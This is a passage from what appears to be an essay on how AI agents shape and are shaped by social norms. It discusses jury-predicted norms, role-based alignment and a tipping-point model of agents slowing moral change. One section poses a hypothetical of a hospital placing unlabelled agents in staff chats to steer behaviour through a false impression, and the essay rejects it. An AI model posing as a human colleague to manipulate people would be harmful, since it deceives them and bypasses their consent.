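4. New cases go to juries regularly, so that the predictions keep up with the community's standards.

Suppose a local official messages a retailer's purchasing agent, urging it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The retailers' trade association could already have declared that members' agents should not give in to political pressure. Hadfield and colleagues also propose adapting existing tools, such as certificates that confirm an agent's identity and conduct, and ratings that record its past behaviour.

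The proposal makes an agent's norms public and easier to correct, a great improvement on leaving them hidden in training data. But a human jury may be too slow for an agent that has to answer within seconds, and a predicted verdict can repeat the errors that models already make about norms. One bad ruling could also affect thousands of agents at once. The hardest question may be which community should decide when an agent deals with several.

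### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) addresses the related question of what developers should train an AI system to follow. The usual answer is people's preferences, but these change, depend partly on existing norms, and may be unacceptable to others. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences favours such a model, although the copyright holders could reasonably object.

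Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects should be able to agree on. A good assistant, for example, admits when it is unsure what someone wants, helps the person make an informed choice, and refuses to harm others. Training already does some of this, because developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they like it.

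This approach fits mixed populations well because an agent that drafts one user's posts and an agent that moderates the whole forum should follow different norms, even if they run on the same model. But it does not end the disagreement, since people also disagree about what a good moderator does. The accepted norms of a role can also be unfair or out of date.

### Steering norms without consent

An operator could also use agents to change a norm deliberately. Suppose a hospital adds unlabelled agents to staff chats that readily admit small mistakes, to encourage staff to report their own. More reporting could save lives. The objection is that staff would change because of a false belief about their colleagues, without hearing a reason or agreeing to anything. The hospital would also be the only judge of whether its aim was good.

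One reply is that an agent's design influences norms anyway. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that AI systems can reinforce norms by consistently rewarding some behaviours and discourage other behaviours through monitoring and moderation. An agent that never admits a mistake also sets an example, so the hospital can't avoid influencing norms.

A second reply is that ordinary norms also form without anyone's consent. But an ordinary person contributes only one example among many, and others can push back, while an operator with hundreds of agents can outnumber everyone who disagrees.

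The first reply is right that operators have to choose, but that doesn't justify hiding the choice. A useful test is whether the method would still work if everyone knew about it. If most of the staff favour reporting mistakes but believe that few others do, the hospital can publish the true figure. Agents can also point out where the hospital's rules conflict and suggest changes, leaving the decision to people. Invented colleagues fail the test because they influence people only while nobody knows what they are.

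### Agents that slow moral change

Agents can also affect norms by not changing. Wynn and colleagues point out that common training methods use a target that developers fix in advance. Even methods that represent many people's values usually treat those values as constant over time. Hadfield (2025) likewise argues in *Alignment is social* that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, and that AI should adapt as human norms change.

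A small extension of the model behind Centola and colleagues' tipping point shows how large the effect could be. Let *c* be the share of the whole group committed to a new convention, *a* the share of agents that never give up the old one, and *f*(*x*) the probability that anyone else uses the new one when a share *x* of the examples they see are new. The next share of new examples is then

*c* + (1 − *a* − *c*) *f*(*x*).

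Without agents, about 17 reformers in a group of 70 people (24%) are enough to change the convention. If 30 such agents join, it takes about 31 reformers (44% of the people). The model describes conventions and assumes that the agents never adapt, so the figures are only illustrative. But moral reforms, too, often begin with a minority who break an accepted norm, and agents that reprimand them would make reform even harder.

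Faster adaptation would reduce this problem, but it would also let agents abandon a good norm as quickly as a bad one. A more cautious safeguard is to stop agents from enforcing a norm once a substantial minority openly disputes it, and leave any sanctions to people. Norms that protect people from serious harm need an exception, because otherwise a determined group of harassers could dispute the rule against harassment and so stop agents from enforcing it.
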